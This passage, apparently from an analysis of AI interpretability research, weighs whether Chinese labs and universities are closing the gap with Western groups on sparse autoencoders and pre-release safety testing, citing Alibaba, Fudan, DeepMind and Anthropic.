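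The counterargument is that if Chinese groups reach each Western method 11 months later and Western companies then move on to the next, the gap stays the same however good the Chinese work is. DeepMind had lowered the priority of SAEs more than a year before Alibaba released its own. The lag also matters more for safety tests than for dictionaries of features, because Anthropic can apply new tools to its strongest models before release, while the largest model in the published Chinese SAE work has 35 billion parameters.

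There is convincing evidence that the gap is closing for universities. Fudan does work that few Western universities match, and mainly lacks the surrounding network of shared tools, fellowships and co-authors. For companies, the evidence favours the view that the gap is not closing. Alibaba published SAEs for its own models almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs, and no Chinese company has publicly shown that it uses interpretability to check what a model might be hiding.
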